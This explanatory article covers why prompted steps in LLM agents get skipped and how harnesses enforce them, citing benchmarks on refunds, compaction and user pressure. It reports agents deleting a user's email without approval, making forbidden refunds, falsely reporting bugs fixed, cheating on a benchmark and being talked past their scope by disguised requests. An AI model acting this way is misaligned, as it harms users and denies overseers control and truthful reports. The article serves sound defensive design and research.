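# Enforcing required steps versus prompting language models to follow safety instructions

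## What is the difference between asking a model to take a step and making the step happen?

A large language model is a program that continues text, drawing each next fragment from a range of likely ones. Companies now build these models into software that looks up orders, changes bookings and pays out money. Some steps in that work have to happen every time. For example, a clinic must have a patient's consent before it releases records, and a company wants a person or program to read the refund policy before it pays a refund.

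A developer can write such a step into the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. This is a prompted step, which the model may skip. The developer can also build the surrounding software to carry out the step itself, or to block a later action until the step is done. This is an enforced step. The rule may be worded the same way in both cases, but a different part of the system determines whether the step happens.

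### How an agent works

Anthropic's December 2024 guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, code fixes the order of the steps in advance. In an agent, a language model directs the process and chooses which tools to use. It runs in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task is over.

The model only handles data such as text. Its context is everything it receives when it produces its next output. The context starts with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's messages, any documents and the results of earlier actions. The model also receives descriptions of its tools, which are the functions it may request. An ordinary program called the harness assembles the context, sends it to the model and processes the output.

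Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes one turn of the tool-use loop. The harness sends the model the context and the list of tools. The model returns either plain text or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments, such as "issue refund" with an order number and an amount. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the context and sends everything to the model again. The loop normally ends when the model responds without a tool call. According to the guide, "The model never runs anything on its own," so a refund request is only text until the developer's code acts on it.

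Control therefore changes hands within each turn. Before the model produces anything, the harness determines what text it will see and which tools it can request. The model then settles whether to call a tool, which one, and with what arguments. After that the harness has the request in hand and can run it, refuse it or do something else first. A prompted step depends on the model's part of the turn. An enforced step sits in the harness's part, or inside the tool. (For a few tools, web search among them, Anthropic's own servers run the request, and the developer's code usually sees it only afterwards. The developer has no opening to refuse there.)

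### One refund, four designs

Suppose a customer tells a software company's support agent that the service was down for two days and asks for a refund. The company's rules require the agent to read the current refund policy and check the customer's entitlement, meaning whether the account qualifies, before it issues the refund.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a similar case. Before giving any refund, the agents had to verify entitlement, open a ticket, and offer first an extension and then a service credit. The tools were simulated, and the researchers work for Skilder, which sells the access-control product they tested.

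In the simplest design, the developer adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the agent to read the policy and check that the customer is entitled to a refund before issuing one. The agent has a separate tool for each step, and nothing in the software connects them, so the refund tool works even if the agent hasn't used the other two.

A developer who worries that the model will answer from memory can have the harness fetch the current policy and place it in the context before the model responds. This is a forced read, because the text arrives regardless of what the model does. The entitlement check is still a prompted step, and the forced read doesn't guarantee that the policy text will change what the model does next.

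The refund tool can also help enforce the entitlement check. It can look for a record of a successful check on the customer and return an error if there is none. Ideally, the model then runs the check and tries again. Such a tool contains a gate, a check outside the model that allows or rejects a proposed action before it runs. This gate needs only a few lines of ordinary code, so it is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same verdict. When a rule requires judgement, such as deciding whether a complaint is reasonable, developers sometimes use a second model call as the gate. That call also runs every time, but its verdict can be wrong.

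The developer can also move the whole procedure into code. The code looks up the policy, runs the check, and issues or declines the refund, calling the model only to write the reply. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue for this approach when a task has a known structure, but concede that open-ended research or brainstorming may go better when the model controls the process. Even with the procedure in code, a model may still classify incoming requests, and if it mistakes a refund request for a technical question, that request never enters the refund procedure.

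| Design | Does the model see the policy? | Does the check come before the refund? | What the model still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted steps | If it asks for the text | If it runs the check | Whether to refund, and in what order to do everything |
| Forced read | Always | If it runs the check | Whether to check and whether to refund |
| Gate in the refund tool | If it asks for the text | Always | Whether to attempt a refund at all |
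| Workflow in code | Only if the code passes it on | Always | The wording of the reply |

A developer can easily combine a forced read with a gated refund tool, and the two fix different problems. Stettler and colleagues distinguish between delivery of a policy (whether the text reached the agent), adherence (whether the agent acted on it), and enforcement (whether something outside the model stopped a premature refund). The forced read handles delivery and the gate handles enforcement, but neither guarantees adherence.

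### Skipped steps and forbidden acts

An agent breaks the rule "always check entitlement before a refund" by leaving out a step, and the rule "never refund more than $500" by doing something forbidden. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) sorts the compliance failures of customer-service agents into these two types, omitted procedural requirements and forbidden actions. It reports that procedural requirements make up most of the written policies in a standard benchmark for such agents, at 67.4% for the airline, 98% for the telecom company and close to 100% for the retailer.

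A harness can block a forbidden action because it arrives as a tool call, but a skipped step produces no call to block. The usual remedy is to make a later action depend on the required step, so that "always check before refunding" becomes "never refund unless a check is on record". *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives a rule of this kind for personal data, under which the agent may not touch the data unless a classification step appears earlier in the run.

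The conversion works only if there is a later action to refuse, and sometimes there is none. Kang and colleagues give the example of telecom troubleshooting, where the agent should diagnose the problem, instruct the customer and verify the result, but may not change any records itself. If it changes none, a gate on record changes never fires. A gate can also fire too late. An agent that has already promised the customer a refund by Friday has broken the procedure, even if the gate then blocks the refund. The paper proves more generally that a checker with the power to block preserves a procedure if and only if it runs at every point where an agent could first depart from that procedure.

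Even someone reading the conversation can easily miss some omissions. In the outage test by Stettler and colleagues, models sometimes wrote a reply that looked right, describing the extension to the customer, but never took the required step of calling the tool that records the offer.

There is some evidence that models also follow "always" rules more consistently than "never" rules in long conversations. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models rules such as "include the incident number in every response" and "never use bullet points". (An "omission constraint" in the title is a prohibition, not a skipped step.) At the sixteenth turn, Mistral Large 3 still included the number every time, while its compliance with the bullet-point ban had dropped from 73% to 33%. This is one author's study of formatting rules,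 and one of the four models with rule-by-rule data showed no such decay. The "always" rules concerned text that belongs in every reply, so the result is only weak evidence that models would follow a rule requiring a lookup before a refund equally well.

Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026), a guide to the company's coding agent, advises developers to move "always" and "never" rules out of the instruction file when they have to hold. For "every time X, always do Y" it recommends a hook, a handler that the harness triggers at a fixed event such as a file edit. The guide explains, "The model choosing to run a formatter is different from the formatter running automatically." For "never do this" it recommends a hook that blocks the call, or a permission setting.

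### Voluntary and enforced compliance

Kaptein and colleagues describe each run of an agent as a path, the sequence of steps from the task to its end. The model picks each step as it goes, so the same agent may take different paths through the same task. In their framework a rule is a function of the path:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity, P is the path so far, s is the step the agent proposes next, and Σ is a record the organisation keeps across all its agents. The output is the probability that taking step s would break the rule. For the refund rule, the output is 1 if s is a refund and P contains no successful entitlement check for that customer, and 0 otherwise. Software that evaluates the function before every step, and refuses the step whenever the output is 1, blocks every unchecked refund attempted through it. Ordinary access permissions cannot do this because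 they typically depend only on A and the type of action, so they either allow the agent to use the refund tool or don't, regardless of what came before.

An instruction in the prompt changes the text that the model works from, but it does not evaluate the function. It makes the model more likely to take a path that includes the check. The model can still take a path without one, and if it then proposes a refund, nothing stops it. According to Qi and colleagues, this is because each choice of what to do next is a draw from a probability distribution, and a stronger model improves the odds of each draw without guaranteeing the result. If the skip rate, the share of cases in which a due step does not happen, is 1%, a company that pays 1,000 refunds a month pays about ten of them unchecked.

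Kaptein and colleagues call compliance voluntary when the agent calls the checking software itself and can skip the call. They call it enforced when no proposed action can run without passing through the check. The prompted refund agent's compliance is voluntary even if its entitlement tool is flawless, because the model still has to call the tool. The check must also run before the action, since software that reads the logs afterwards can report an unchecked refund but cannot prevent it. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that builds an engine of the kind they recommend. The distinction holds whether or not that product works well, because it follows from who acts at which point in the tool loop.

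Experiments show the same gap. In episodes that posed a threat to the policy, the agent in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) made forbidden calls over 98% of the time when it did not have the policy. With the policy in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 still made them in about 13 to 15% of episodes. Adding the policy to the prompt is a simple measure that brought a large improvement, but rates from such episodes don't indicate rates for ordinary customers. In the outage test by Stettler and colleagues, agents with all tools available from the start paid a premature refund in 9 of 30 runs with guidance alone, and in none of 30 with a gate on the refund tool.

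A model's good record in tests does not make the gate redundant. In another of the Skilder scenarios, a professional-sounding request hid two violations, and Claude Opus 4.7 handled it correctly in all ten runs with the forbidden tools within reach. But ten clean runs are statistically compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true failure rate of about one in four, and even a much longer clean record would cover only the conditions tested. Anthropic says that Claude follows a prompted prohibition most of the time but may not in long sessions, in ambiguous situations, or under prompt injection, in which a file or message contains planted text that the model takes for an instruction. Its documentation for Claude Code describes the instruction files that users write as "context, not enforced configuration". *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules that exist only in a prompt "Pretty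 Please" enforcement and advises against relying on them where a hard mechanism is available.

### What enforcement does not promise

Enforcing a step ensures that it happens, but it may still be done badly or make no difference. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that arrange care for patients, includes a playbook on when the agent must obtain consent. Agents opened it in 76% of runs, but those that had read the rule still often broke it, for example by scheduling care without the patient's permission. Forcing agents to open the playbook would have ensured that they read it in the other 24% of runs, but it would not have stopped them from breaking the rule after reading it.

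A gate tests only what its designer thought to test. If the refund tool verifies only that some entitlement check took place, an agent that checked the wrong account will pass. The gate also has to cover every route to the action. Kaptein and colleagues concede that an agent able to write and run code could bypass the gate by calling the payment system directly, so they treat complete enforcement as an assumption about the environment rather than a proven result.

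The over-limit scenario from Stettler and colleagues shows that a gate can enforce its limit while the agent still handles the case wrongly. The person operating the agent asked for an immediate $1,200 refund for a customer, but the refund tool had a limit of $500, and the right response was to escalate the case without paying anything. In 60 runs with this limit in place, no refund above $500 went out, although only one run attempted one. In nine runs, however, the model paid the customer $500, which the limit allowed but nobody had asked for. To prevent those payments, the refund tool would have needed a further condition, such as a record that the customer had accepted the smaller sum or that a manager had approved it.

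## How reliably do models take a step they are only told to take?

How often models skip a step they are only told to take varies widely. In tests from 2025 and 2026, strong models nearly always followed a handful of clear rules in a short exchange. They did much worse when the prompt contained dozens of rules, when the harness had replaced the conversation with a summary, or when a user pushed for an exception. Results also vary a lot by task, so one agent may get some requests right on every attempt and others almost never.

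### What τ²-bench measures

Many researchers test customer-service agents on τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark, or its 2025 successor, τ²-bench. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), each τ-bench task has a simulated customer with a goal (such as changing to an earlier flight), a database of accounts and orders, and policy rules for the agent to follow. A second language model plays the customer. The agent gets the policy in writing, along with tools for looking up and changing records. τ²-bench adds telecom support, where the customer has to make some fixes on their own device and the agent can only give instructions for them.

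A run succeeds if the database ends in the right state and the agent has given the customer the information the task requires. Nothing in the basic set-up forces the agent to follow the policy, so the score reflects how well it complies when only prompted. The score also reflects general competence, since an agent can skip no steps and still fail by misunderstanding the customer.

A company wants an agent that handles the same request correctly every time, and an average over single attempts doesn't show that. τ-bench therefore has a second measure, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over tasks. If the agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

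pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. For example, a task with three successes in four attempts scores 3/4 at k = 1, 3/6 at k = 2 and zero at k = 4.

Kang and colleagues ran GPT 5.4 four times on every task, with the policy in its prompt and no outside checks:

| Domain | Tasks | Success in one attempt (pass^1) | Success in all four (pass^4) |
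|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 64.0% | 46.0% |
| Retail | 114 | 80.0% | 59.6% |
| Telecom | 114 | 38.4% | 19.3% |

On the airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all four attempts 72% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 48% of the time.

The telecom figure probably isn't typical of strong models. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) gives the telecom tasks a very low score for resistance to saturation, which suggests that leading models already do well on them. Some runs are also graded incorrectly. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench run in which the customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the other flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grader failed the run because its reference answer, $1,628, included the cancelled reservations. According to *SEATauBench* (2026), researchers have published corrected airline and retail tasks, but the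 latest release left the telecom tasks unchanged.

### Why small error rates add up

If an agent takes each step of a twenty-step procedure 99% of the time and the failures are independent, it has an 82% chance of completing every step. At 95% per step, the chance is only 36%. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, who calls a system with 95% reliability per step "chaotic" over twenty steps. Qi and colleagues also argue against letting a model direct a long procedure because failures compound across steps.

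The 82% figure assumes that failures are independent. With twenty 1% chances of failure, at most 20% of runs can contain a failure, so at least 80% must be complete. If every failure fell in the same 1% of runs, 99% would be complete. Independence therefore gives a result close to the worst case, and the share of complete runs would be higher if failures clustered in the same runs.

The telecom results can be used to test a related assumption, that every full attempt at a task is equally likely to succeed. If GPT 5.4 had a 38.4% chance on every attempt at every task, it would succeed four times in a row on two or three of the 114 tasks (about 2%). It did so on 22 tasks (19.3%). Those tasks account for 88 of its 175 successes. On the other 92 tasks, it succeeded in only about 24% of attempts.

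The mistake is to assume that all tasks have the same success rate, though attempts at any one task may still be independent. If task i has success rate p_i, then pass^k is the average of p_i^k, which is larger than the average rate raised to the power k whenever the rates differ. For example, an agent that always succeeds at one task and always fails at another has an average success rate of 50% and a pass^4 of 50%. If its success rate were 50% on both tasks, its pass^4 would be about 6%.

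The kind of task explains part of the clustering. In 43 of the telecom tasks, the agent had to avoid a forbidden change. In the other 71, it had to complete an allowed change after taking the steps the policy required. GPT 5.4 succeeded in all four attempts on 19 of the 43 tasks but on only three of the 71. Some of this gap may overstate how well the agent avoids forbidden changes, because an agent that makes no progress also leaves the database unchanged.

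Older results show the same pattern. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites the original τ-bench finding that GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at retail tasks but completed 25% of the tasks in all eight attempts. If every task had the same 61% chance of success on each attempt, the second figure would have been about 2%.

Because of this clustering, a developer can learn little about any particular request from an average success rate. Trying again won't help much with a task that the agent nearly always fails. Running each type of request several times is more useful because it shows which ones keep failing.

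### Too many rules at once

System prompts tend to grow, because each new problem leads someone to add a rule. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested what happens as the rules accumulate. He asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules, and checked every rule with ordinary code. Five rules were always present, among them a required first word, an exact closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest named words that the essay had to include or avoid. Each percentage below is the share of 160 essays that satisfied every rule:

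| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

Some of this decline occurs because more rules give the model more chances to break one. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that models' accuracy on each instruction held fairly steady as instructions were added, while their chance of satisfying all of them fell. Eliav's results show a steeper decline than this effect would produce. Claude Sonnet 5 satisfied all the rules 94% of the time when there were ten. With the same per-rule accuracy, it would have satisfied all forty about 77% of the time, but it did so only 24% of the time. The added rules were simpler than the fixed five, so harder rules can't explain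 the difference. Either the model follows each rule less reliably when there are more of them, or the rules interfere with one another.

Rewriting the prompt didn't reliably help. Eliav tried the rules as headed lists, plain text, prose and tables, and no format was consistently best. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's compliance with individual rules by 6.6 percentage points when there were 160 rules, lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7 points and made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5's. Developers should therefore retest their arrangement of the rules when they switch models.

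The experiment is stricter than most real work because every rule applied to every essay, whereas a refund agent with forty rules may need only four of them for a given customer. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its rules concern wording rather than actions. But it suggests that adding a fortieth rule to a prompt can make the model less likely to follow the other thirty-nine. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) proposes measuring how many rules a model can follow at a chosen level of accuracy. Its worked example uses GPT-4o mini, an old model, so its numbers are weak evidence about current models.

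### Long conversations

An instruction can also lose its effect because a lot of text comes after it. Mistral Large 3, for example, followed Gamage's formatting bans less and less as the conversation went on. A model may also fail to find the relevant text. In a second experiment, Eliav filled the context with descriptions of invented places, guilds and creatures and asked about individual facts. All five models answered almost perfectly up to about 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At a nominal 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 38% of questions correctly when the descriptions were in plain text, and 82 to 87% in the other formats. Claude Sonnet 5 did well for longer, but at 512,000 tokens it answered 67 to 87% correctly, depending on the format.

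Recalling a fact on request is easier than remembering, unprompted, that a rule applies. Even so, an agent can keep following a rule as its context grows. In an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent worked through an inbox under a rule not to act without approval. It followed the rule in all 100 sessions while the context grew to 100,000 tokens. Violations began after the harness shortened the context.

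### What compaction drops

When a conversation approaches the model's context limit, most harnesses compact it. A model summarizes the work so far, and the agent continues from the summary. If the summary omits an instruction, the agent cannot follow it.

This appears to have happened to Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, in February 2026. She connected OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to her email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent then "lost my original instruction" and started deleting emails. She had to run to the computer to stop it.

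Accounts differ on the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. Both accounts and the explanation rely on Yue's own posts. She added that she had earlier removed every instruction she could find telling the agent to be proactive, but might have missed one.

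Wang and colleagues then reproduced the situation under controlled conditions. They told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest deletions and not to act until the user said so. After compaction, they sent a scripted message that told the agent to continue but did not approve anything. The agent deleted email in 30 of the 100 sessions. The compaction summary kept the rule against acting without approval in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted email in two of those, compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the user repeated the rule straight after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions. In one session the summary had changed the job to deleting promotional email and spam, which may help explain why a reminder was not always enough.

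*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found the same mechanism across seven models. The agents received a company rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No model broke a rule while the full conversation was in view. After compaction, the overall violation rate rose to 30%, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 19%. For five of the models, a separate model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. The agents never broke the rule when the summary contained it, but broke it 38% of the time when it was missing, almost the same share as in the inbox experiment.

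The model that writes the summary can affect how often rules are broken more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Chen's rates are high because he deliberately asked for very short summaries. When he allowed 300 words instead of 15, violations fell from 28% to 7%.

Where the instruction sits also matters. Many harnesses leave the system prompt untouched when they compact the conversation, and Chen found no increase in violations for rules placed there. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points when the same rules were in a user's message, and by 33 points for rules in a tool's output. A refund rule is therefore fairly safe from this failure if it is in the developer's system prompt, but not if the agent looked it up earlier with a tool.

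*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on programming jobs that last for hours. One benchmark, ProgramBench, asks an agent to rebuild an existing program under three rules. The agent may not copy the program, use the internet or derive its version from the original. On average, the first summary of the agent's work left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two, even though the summarising prompt explicitly said to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. These omissions didn't explain the cheating the paper reports, because it began before the first summary.

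The researchers also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it can do so without knowing which steps it must not skip. An agent can often recover what it was building from its files, but a request to ask before deleting anything may exist only in the conversation.

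Wang and colleagues report that summaries kept 17% of user constraints on average, while Salle and colleagues found that 81% survived. Wang's study mostly used smaller models to write the summaries and placed artificial constraints in long transcripts, many of which combined separate conversations. Salle's study used real sessions and counted instructions about features, which nearly always survive. For current coding agents, a more realistic estimate is that one compaction loses about a third of the rules about procedure, though this estimate comes from a small sample.

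### Users who push for an exception

Users can also talk an agent out of a step its prompt requires, sometimes without meaning to. In an adversarial version of the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues used simulated customers who made false claims about what they were entitled to. The unguarded GPT 5.4 agent made the forbidden change in 20% of trials, even though the policy was in its prompt throughout. Like the policy, a customer's claim is just text in the context, and nothing forced the agent to check the claim against the records before acting.

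Disguising an off-topic request as relevant can make a model less likely to refuse it. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) wrote system prompts for 21 specialised agents, such as one that only books medical appointments, and sent them questions outside their job. Across 20 open-weight models, the agents failed to refuse 12% of plainly off-topic questions and 71% of the same questions when they were disguised as relevant. One disguised question presented converting a mixed number into a fraction as part of a "compliance audit" of a patient's transaction.

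The results suggest that testing an agent only with obvious cases can miss failures, although most of these models date from 2025 and some questions were deliberately disguised. Qwen-3 235B refused 99% of the plain questions but only 29% of the disguised ones. Reminding the models of their system prompt improved results by up to 41 percentage points (for Llama-3.3 70B), so some failures occurred because the model did not apply a rule in its context.

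### When the task looks finished

A model can also easily miss a required step when the customer already seems to have what they wanted. Ordinary benchmark scores can hide these omissions because they mainly measure the final result. Kang and colleagues therefore reviewed 160 unguarded telecom runs. Working independently from the written policy, two of the researchers listed the steps each task required, in order, including identification, consent and a final check that the fix had worked. They then agreed on one list.

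Only 28 of the 160 runs (17.5%) reached the right result with every required step in order. About 79 reached the right result regardless of the steps, so nearly two thirds of the successes involved a skipped or misplaced step. The agents passed 86% of the individual checks in those runs, so a fairly good rate per step again produced a poor rate per procedure. A company that judged the agents only by whether they got customers' phones working would miss most of the problem.

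The audit doesn't show how many of the missing steps came last, but there are other signs that agents tend to stop early. In the usual tool loop, a reply without a tool call ends the run, so any remaining steps never happen. Salle and colleagues changed the harness to deal with this when they had agents reproduce research papers. Each time a model replied without calling a tool, the harness sent a message telling it to take the next step and that it had plenty of time left. Qi and colleagues describe a similar problem in software work, where an agent reports a bug as fixed before the test has run, but they offer it as part of an argument and don't measure how often it happens.

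### What training adds

Model developers have tried to use training to make models follow prompted rules more reliably. One method teaches a model to rank instructions by their source. During training, the model sees conflicting instructions, such as a user message that contradicts the system prompt, and is rewarded for following the developer's. Instructions in web pages or tool results rank below the user's. A model trained this way should be harder to argue out of a required refund check.

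The other method, which OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, teaches a model the content of a written safety policy. The model learns from examples of reasoning that refer to the relevant parts of the policy, and further training rewards answers that comply with it. The model can then recall the policy while it reasons, without the text in its context. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research used this method to train the o3 model against covert misbehaviour, such as secretly sabotaging a task. The rate of this misbehaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%.

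OpenAI used both methods on its gpt-oss models, so the results above partly test those methods. In the inbox experiment, gpt-oss-120b followed the approval rule in every session while the rule was in its context, but deleted email in 30% of sessions after compaction. As a specialised agent in OffTopicEval, it refused 80% of plainly off-topic questions but only 36% of disguised ones. Training can make a model respect the developer's instructions, but the model still needs the relevant instruction in its context and has to recognise that it applies.

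Rules that a model learned in training last better than rules it is only given in the prompt. Chen found that compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points and violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, by six. The increase was smaller for the safety norms because models often refuse to violate them whether or not the prompt mentions them. But a general model won't have learned the steps a company most needs to spell out, such as an airline's refund procedure. Kang and colleagues point out that further training on a company's own policies is often unavailable or impractical for the large closed models.

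Extra reasoning doesn't reliably make up for this. Lei and colleagues compared Qwen-3 models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Turning thinking on raised the share of disguised questions that the 30B model rejected from 24% to 93%, but lowered the 32B model's share from 17% to 4%.

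## How is an instruction turned into a required step?

Developers have seven common ways to turn an instruction into a required step. In each, code runs at a fixed point in the tool loop: before the model produces anything, while it writes a tool call, after it proposes the call, or when it tries to finish.

Claude Code's hooks cover most of these points. A hook has an event, an optional filter and a handler, which is usually a script. For example, a developer can register a script for the event "before a tool call" and filter it to the refund tool. When the model requests a refund, Claude Code starts the script and passes it the tool's name and arguments. When the script ends, it returns a number called an exit code. According to Anthropic, exit code 0 means that the script does not block the call. Exit code 2 blocks it, and Claude Code then gives the model the script's error message as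 the reason.

A hook ensures only that its handler runs whenever its event occurs. The model can still choose different plans, edits and tool calls, as nader's practitioner's guide *Agent Hooks* points out.

### Putting text into the context

A harness can force a read with a short script. In Claude Code, anything a script prints when a session starts or the user submits a prompt goes into the context. The session-start event also fires after every compaction, so a script can restore the refund rules each time.

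Claude Code also lets a script add instructions for the summary before compaction begins. This is weaker because a model still writes the summary and may drop rules it was told to keep, as happened in Salle and colleagues' tests.

A script can also choose which text to insert based on the request. One of nader's scripts looks for the words "refund", "billing", "invoice", "payment" and "checkout" in the user's prompt and adds a reminder about payment rules if it finds one. This keeps the standing instructions short, but a prompt that says "I want my money back" doesn't trigger the reminder. Inserting the text every time is safer for a rule that matters.

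Anthropic also limits each piece of text from a hook to 10,000 characters. If a refund policy is longer than that, Claude Code saves it to a file and gives the model the file's location and a preview of up to 2,000 characters, with no instruction to open the file. A developer who adds a few paragraphs to the policy could therefore make reading the full policy optional without noticing.

Anthropic advises developers to write inserted text as plain facts, such as "The deployment target is production". If the text looks like a command from outside the conversation, the model may treat it as a prompt injection and show it to the user instead of using it as context.

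Developers who build their own harness also have to decide where the text goes. The system prompt is at the start of the context, so if it changes partway through a conversation, the provider can't reuse its stored processing of everything that follows. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes how the harness can instead add a new system message when the rule becomes relevant. The model treats this message as an instruction from the developer, not as ordinary user text.

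### Forcing a tool call

A harness can also require the model to call a tool. OpenAI and Anthropic both provide a setting for this, `tool_choice`, which the harness sends with each request. By default, the model decides whether to call a tool. The developer can instead require it to call any of the available tools, or a particular one.

A refund agent's harness could force a call to the entitlement check in one request and then return to the default. If every request forced a call, the loop would never end.

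According to Anthropic's July 2026 documentation, the API forces a tool call by prefilling the model's reply, which means it writes the beginning of the call and the model continues from there. Anthropic notes that the model therefore can't write an explanation before the call, even if the prompt asks for one.

Forcing a model to call one tool doesn't necessarily stop it from calling others in the same turn. In *Tool choice*, a tutorial that Anthropic has since updated, Albert (2024) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 a calculator and a tool for recording the sentiment of a tweet. One tweet said that the writer had four cats, had just adopted two more, and wanted readers to guess the total. When the model could choose, it called only the calculator. When Albert forced it to call the sentiment tool, it called both tools in the same turn. Developers who want exactly one call also have to switch off parallel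 calls.

A model that is forced to make a call can still get the arguments wrong. If the customer hasn't given an order number, the model still has to put something in that field, and Anthropic warns that its Haiku models may infer missing values. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model supply arguments that their code already has. If the harness has the order number, it should pass it directly to the refund function.

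OpenAI also recommends combining functions that always run in sequence. For example, a developer can put the entitlement check inside the refund function, so that one request from the model runs both and the model cannot leave out the check.

#### Conflicts with reasoning

Forced tool calls can conflict with reasoning modes. As of late 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts them, but Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 return an error. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* tells developers to let the model decide whether to call the tool, name the tool in the instructions, and turn on strict mode, which makes the arguments fit the required format. This turns an enforced step back into a prompted one, because strict mode doesn't make the model call the tool.

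Always-on reasoning can't fully explain the restriction, because Claude Fable 5 also always reasons but accepts forced calls. OpenAI's guide lists forced calls without restricting them for reasoning models.

There is little public evidence on whether forcing a tool call makes answers worse. In Albert's two unforced examples, Haiku 5.5 used 159 and 73 tokens of reasoning. When forced to call the sentiment tool on the same tweets, it used none. Narrative, a software vendor whose API refuses requests that combine forced calls with reasoning, says a model that silently stops reasoning gives measurably worse answers. Anthropic wrote in its July documentation that its testing found no reason to expect lower performance. Neither company gives figures. The loss is probably small when the arguments are obvious, as in looking up an order by its number, and larger when the model has to work them out.

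If a model rejects forced calls, the harness can usually run the step itself, which works with any model. For example, an entitlement check needs only an order number, so once the harness has that number, it can run the check and add the result to the context.

### Making the output fit a schema

A schema describes the fields an output must contain and the values each field may hold. Developers can require a model's output to fit a schema through constrained decoding, which controls the output as the model writes it.

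A model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software normally picks one according to those probabilities. In constrained decoding, a separate program keeps track of what the model has written so far and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one:

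p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), for an allowed token t, with the sum over all allowed tokens u

A required field works the same way. The program rules out the token that would close the record until the model has written that field.

The constraint can also hide the model's uncertainty. Suppose a schema has a field called `entitled`, which must be true or false. After writing the field's name, the model assigns a probability of 60% to a quotation mark (the start of "unknown"), 30% to `true`, and 10% to `false`. The schema doesn't allow a quotation mark there, so the program removes it, and the probabilities become 75% for `true` and 25% for `false`. Without the constraint, the model would most likely have written "unknown", but now it will probably write `true`, meaning that the customer is entitled.

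A better schema would allow a third value, null, meaning empty. OpenAI's strict mode requires every field, so developers make a field optional by allowing it to be null. They should do this wherever "not known" is a possible answer.

Even a well-designed field records only what the model wrote. A model can fill in `entitlement_checked: true` without running the check, and the output will still pass schema validation. To confirm that the check ran, the code has to inspect the record of tool calls.

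Developers should also make sure that the constraint is on. If they don't set strict mode explicitly, OpenAI's Responses API tries to make their schema compatible with it. If that fails, the API falls back to unconstrained output and marks the tool as not strict. If developers turn on strict mode explicitly, the API rejects an incompatible schema instead.

#### Does it make answers worse?

Studies disagree on whether these constraints reduce the quality of answers, and the best-known ones used models that are now old. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) found that models did worse on reasoning problems when they had to answer in a strict format, though some classification results improved. Part of the problem was the order of the fields. In one test, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't affect the answer.

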